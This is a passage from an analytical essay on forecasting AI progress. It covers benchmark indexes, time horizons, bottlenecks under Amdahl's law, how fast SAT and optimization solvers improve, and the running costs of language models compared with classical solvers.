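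The scenario AI 2027 and the economic model GATE, both from 2025, also project the effects of growing computation and better algorithms. The AI 2027 team has since built the AI Futures Model, and METR (2026) notes that one of its researchers published a simpler version in February. Other forecasters only extend the index or the horizon curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, does this in its simple forecasts.

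| Forecast | What has to change smoothly | Does it assume that architecture hardly matters? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency | largely: enough computation should suffice with roughly known methods |
| Compute-centric model | the share of tasks AI can do as effective compute grows | largely: a better design counts as extra computation |
| AI 2027 and GATE | training efficiency | partly: the gains are the same at every budget |
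| AI Futures Model | horizons and the speed of AI research | partly: it also counts better algorithms as extra computation |
| Trend of the index or of horizons | the measured scores | no: new architectures can be part of the trend |

Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If algorithms become four times as efficient, a model trained with the same amount of computation counts as using four times as much. Gundlach and colleagues' results are a problem for this method because the efficiency gain from a new design may depend on how much computation is used. If so, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as hardware growth.

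The multiplier also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A forecaster using the LSTM baseline could therefore project years of algorithmic progress from models that all share the same design.

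The forecasters have acknowledged some of these weaknesses. Cotra's 2020 report assigned a 10% probability to the possibility that none of its anchors would be enough. Davidson states that his framework assumes a link between computation and capability. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, but METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

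Cotra, who now works at METR, also had to revise a horizon forecast within weeks. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66 hours), she raised her forecast to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours is closer to her original forecast, but it comes from a harder set of tasks, so it doesn't show that the revision was wrong.

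Cotra also questions whether time horizons will remain meaningful as they lengthen. People can rarely divide an hour of debugging among several workers, but they can split most month-long software projects into smaller jobs. If AI agents learn to do the same, a model that reliably finishes 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any length. She doubts this will work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well enough could itself take two months.

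## What the exceptions change in a forecast

Forecasters who extend an index or a horizon curve usually ignore SAT solvers and chess engines. Ignoring them is often harmless, because the forecast is about human jobs or because the model can run the solver. It causes errors when a forecaster applies an average to one field, or assumes people will adopt a model as soon as it is good enough.

### One flat field among ten

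None of the 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI lists for its index mainly tests classical planning, SAT solving or prediction from ordinary tables. The list does include chess puzzles, a task where search-based methods do well. Stockfish supplied the answers, so it could presumably score close to 100% for a fraction of a cent.

For its index, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Researchers have little reason to build an AI benchmark from problems that a free program already solves, so the index probably under-represents such problems. It also requires scores between 0 and 1, which excludes Elo ratings such as chess rating lists and TabArena's main scale.

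An average can hide a field that isn't improving. Suppose an index averages ten fields that all start at 20%, and nine gain ten points a year while the tenth stays at 20%.

| Year | Nine rising fields | Flat field | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 38 |
| 4 | 60 | 20 | 56 |
| 6 | 80 | 20 | 74 |

The average rises by exactly nine points a year, so its shape doesn't reveal the flat field. A forecaster who extends the line to year 8 will correctly predict an average of 92, but will be 72 points too high if they expect the same score in the flat field. Leaving that field out of the index would only increase the yearly rise from nine points to ten.

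A field with little progress may be even harder to see in Epoch AI's index than in a plain average. If scores on a benchmark hardly rise with general capability, the index's formula gives the benchmark a shallow slope, so it has little influence on a model's overall score. When Epoch AI compared individual benchmarks with the index, the median correlation was 0.90, but the lowest was 0.46.

Selection is therefore a good reason not to apply the index beyond the fields it covers, but not a reason to doubt progress within them. Some of the index's benchmarks, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, consist of professional tasks.

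### Competing with people

Most forecasts compare AI with people, and people also lose to solvers. Chess engines have been stronger than any coach for many years, but people still hire coaches. A language model that explained the game well could take over a coach's work without ever beating Stockfish. Similarly, a model that plans deliveries worse than a classical planner may still plan them better than the person who does it now.

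If that person already uses a planner, the fair comparison is with a model that has the same planner. The planner then helps both equally, so the result depends on which is better at stating the problem and detecting plans that make no sense.

Comparing a model with people doesn't make its results look better if it loses to them too. On Epoch AI's chess puzzles, for example, the best human players did far better than any frontier model had when the benchmark came out. The humans also solved a slightly harder subset of the puzzles, on which models score an average of 5.4 percentage points lower than on the full set.

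Models also don't overtake people at a single point. According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, most people score almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI puzzles but close to chance on tests like GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. One number can't rank both groups correctly on both tests, so the post uses four separate skills.

### When part of a job needs a solver

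A weakness in one task can hold up a whole job. Amdahl's law, which comes from parallel computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of the work gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets.

Suppose a transport planner works 40 hours a week, eight of them with a route solver. The planner spends seven of those eight hours stating conditions and checking routes, and one waiting for the solver to run. Suppose also that a language model does every task it can do ten times as fast as the planner.

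| Arrangement | Other work | Stating and checking | Solver running | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone with the solver | 32 | 7 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Model can't use the solver, so the person keeps that part | 3.2 | 7 | 1 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Model uses the solver | 3.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Model uses the solver, and a person checks for two hours | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |

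Suppose a job takes a person 40 hours, including eight hours of routing that a model does poorly but a solver can do in one. If the model can't use the solver, those eight hours remain however fast the model becomes, so the job can get at most five times faster. If it can use the solver, the limit rises to 40 times, or about 13 times if a person must spend two hours checking the result. Current agents can usually run code, so in many jobs human checking will probably limit the speed-up more than the model's weakness at routing.

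The result depends on the share of work that people must keep doing, which nobody knows well. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that published estimates come from studies of how people spend their time now. The work may need much less time. If a ten-minute check is as good as a two-hour one, the last row is too pessimistic.

A firm can also respond by doing more work instead of finishing sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Gustafson's law as the counterpoint to Amdahl's because Gustafson's assumes that the problem grows while the time stays fixed. The transport planner could still spend eight hours on routing and use the other 32 to do ten times as much of everything else. That is valuable only if the firm needs more quotes and reports but not more routes.

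The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the same reasoning to whole economies in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat tasks as "weak links", which means that plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. With two tasks and an elasticity of substitution of one half, their way of combining tasks gives the same formula as Amdahl's law. In their January draft, automation speeds up growth for decades, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been otherwise, and only 19% higher in 2060.

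Those numbers are provisional. The draft relied on ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had already automated, which the authors call the weak link in their results. The January draft also puts machine productivity growth at least five percentage points a year above that of workers and other factors. In March, Jones and Tonetti put the lead over workers at three points or more. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

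Solvers are seldom the bottleneck. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones notes that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Where a good solver exists, the calculation already takes little time or compute. The slow part is turning a real problem into one the solver accepts, and chess ratings and SAT scores are poor measures of how well a model does that.

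Forecasters have had a similar dispute about AI research. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises the AI 2027 scenario, which assumes that a superhuman AI researcher would speed up progress 25-fold and a superintelligence 2,000-fold. By Amdahl's law, a 25-fold speed-up is possible only if at most 4% of the original work continues at human speed, and a 2,000-fold speed-up only if at most 0.05% does.

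*Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* replies that a system counts as a superhuman researcher only if it beats people at every research task, including the one that would otherwise be the bottleneck. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the critic accepted the point and withdrew the claim that bottlenecks would limit progress after each milestone, but said that the milestones might take longer to reach. Under these definitions, one persistent weakness delays the start of the acceleration but doesn't slow it afterwards.

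### Solvers improve too

While a language model is catching up with a solver, the solver is also improving. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected improvement rates for several kinds of program. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared old and new solvers for linear and mixed-integer programming on the same modern computer. Linear programming finds the best values for quantities subject to linear conditions, and mixed-integer programming requires some of those values to be whole numbers.

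| Field | Period | Progress | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solving | 2007–2011 | 5–15% a year from software | Grace |
| Chess engines | about four decades | 50 Elo points a year, roughly half from hardware | Grace |
| Linear programming | 2001–2020 | 9 times faster from software, 20 times from hardware | Koch and colleagues |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2001–2020 | 50 times faster from software, 20 times from hardware | Koch and colleagues |

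The SAT figure depends on how one weights the problems. In Grace's tables, the best solving time fell by 19% a year on 189 practical and handcrafted problems that appeared in successive competitions. It fell by 9% a year on the easiest and 24% on the hardest.

For mixed-integer programming, the 50-fold gain is equivalent to 22% a year, but it covers only problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. The old solvers couldn't finish 149 of the 240 problems in one standard collection, and the new solvers typically solved these in under two minutes. Koch and colleagues show that they could have reported a speed-up anywhere from 37-fold to 8,125-fold on this collection by changing the time limit and the penalty for unsolved problems.

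That helps explain why published figures differ so much. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives a gain of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s, including hardware. Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* puts the historic gain at a trillion-fold. Developers also tune new solvers on the standard collections, so even the 50-fold figure may be somewhat too high.

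Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, separated the effects of software and hardware by running modern solvers on a 1999 computer. They tested the solvers on 200 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes for each.

| Problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Best solver from 1996–2003 | 73 | 93 |
| Best solver from 2016–2019 | 106 | 195 |

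The new computer alone added 20 solved problems and the new software alone added 33, but together they added 122. Progress in SAT solving has also been uneven. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) ran three decades of winning solvers on the same hardware and found mostly slow yearly gains, with a jump every three to five years. All four authors have a stake in the SAT Competition as entrants or organisers, but the overall improvement appeared on problem sets from six years.

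These rates make it possible to estimate when a gap will close. Suppose a model costs R times as much as a solver for the same result. If the model's cost falls by a factor of m each year and the solver's by a factor of s, the costs meet after

t = log R / (log m − log s)

years. Take a model that costs 1,000 times as much and becomes three times cheaper every year, which is an assumed rate. It would catch a solver that never improved in 6.3 years. Koch and colleagues' combined gain from software and hardware is about 1,000-fold in 20 years, or 41% a year, and against a solver improving at that rate the model needs 9.2 years. If the solver's cost falls as fast as the model's, the gap never closes.

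The assumption that models and solvers improve at independent rates may soon fail. Language models now help to write solvers, so better models could also make solvers improve faster.

### Sudden jumps

A steady average rate of progress is a poor guide to how a single ability will improve. In the planning test, the share of tasks solved jumped from 6% with GPT-4.1 to 57% with GPT-5. A jump of that size in one field adds about five points to an equally weighted average of ten fields, but a jump in one benchmark adds less than one point to a similar average of 59 benchmarks, which is easy to miss.

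An index can rise smoothly even if every field in it advances in jumps. If ten fields each jumped by 50 points, one field per year, their average would rise by five points a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) attributes the smooth progress of linear programming solvers partly to averaging over many problems of different difficulty.

The jump in planning was somewhat less abrupt than the two OpenAI models suggest. Corrêa and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose first version came out before GPT-4.1, solved 157 of the 360 tasks. Improvement also varied widely between domains within one family of reasoning models. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the number of solved Floortile tasks rose from 4 to 26 out of 45, while the number for Sokoban rose only from 11 to 14.

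A straight line through the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 would have predicted that language models needed about 25 more years to match the best planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched it within about a year. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extending a trend works better for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks AI can't do yet, it favors reasoning from first principles, for example from how much computation the brain uses.

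For an ability that models still lack, a yearly probability is often better than a curve because it doesn't assume steady improvement. If a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance each year that a gap will close, the chance that it is still open after three years is 0.7³, or 34%. The yearly probability is hard to choose, because researchers have followed few such gaps from beginning to end.

### Equal quality at a higher price

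Even after a model matches a solver, users may have no reason to switch. A warehouse that replans every minute needs 525,600 plans a year. If the model uses 20,000 tokens per plan at $10 per million, each plan costs 20 cents and a year of planning costs about $105,000. A classical planner that takes five seconds per plan, at five cents per core-hour, costs about $37 a year. The warehouse would keep the planner unless the model's plans were much better or the planner was very expensive to set up and maintain.

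A dispatcher who earns $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on each plan costs $5 per plan, 25 times as much as the language model. High running costs can therefore keep language models from replacing solvers long after the models have become cheaper than people.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives a task to a machine when

ψ_k / r ≥ ψ_ℓ / w

where ψ_k and ψ_ℓ are the amounts that one unit of machinery and one unit of labour produce, and r and w are what they cost. At the moment of switching, the two sides are equal, so the switch itself brings no gain in productivity. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. The economic effect of an ability can therefore arrive years after a benchmark first detects it.

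Because of cost, firms may also use AI for far fewer tasks than it can do. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that firms could profitably automate only 4.6% of tasks with AI. Models have improved a lot since then, so the number is probably out of date, but a forecast of adoption still has to account for which tasks are worth automating at current prices.

Running costs matter most in forecasts where AI speeds up its own development. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats cheaper models as equivalent to population growth, because they let a laboratory run more automated researchers. If models become more capable but no cheaper to run, the number of automated researchers stays fixed. In the paper's model, capability gains alone can't keep growth exponential when that number is fixed.

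### General trends or separate fields

For a field with little data of its own, supporters of general trends reasonably argue that the general trend is a better first guess than no change. Scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, so a model that improves overall will usually improve in any given field too. Progress in planning also supports their view. Sceptics treated planning as a lasting exception in 2024, but the exception had largely disappeared by 2026.

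But Epoch AI calculated those correlations from benchmarks it had selected, and warns that they rest on relatively few observations. The correlations are weakest as evidence about the kinds of task those benchmarks leave out.

Others prefer to forecast each field separately. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for single professions, such as law or accounting, which weight each ability by how often it appears in that profession's work. Such an index suits a forecast about accountants better than a general average. Weighting by frequency can still mislead. Work with the solver takes up only a fifth of the transport planner's week, but if the model can't do it, the job as a whole can get at most five times faster.

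Separate forecasts also rest on less data. Epoch AI calculates a model's score for a field from as few as two benchmarks, so one unusual result can look like a change of trend. It also puts every field on the same scale as the general index. A mathematics score of 160 means that a model does as well in mathematics as one would expect given a general score of 160, so if every model were bad at mathematics, their scores would still look normal. To find a gap between models and solvers, a forecaster has to run both on the same problems and record what each solves and the hardware it uses, as Corrêa and colleagues did for planning.
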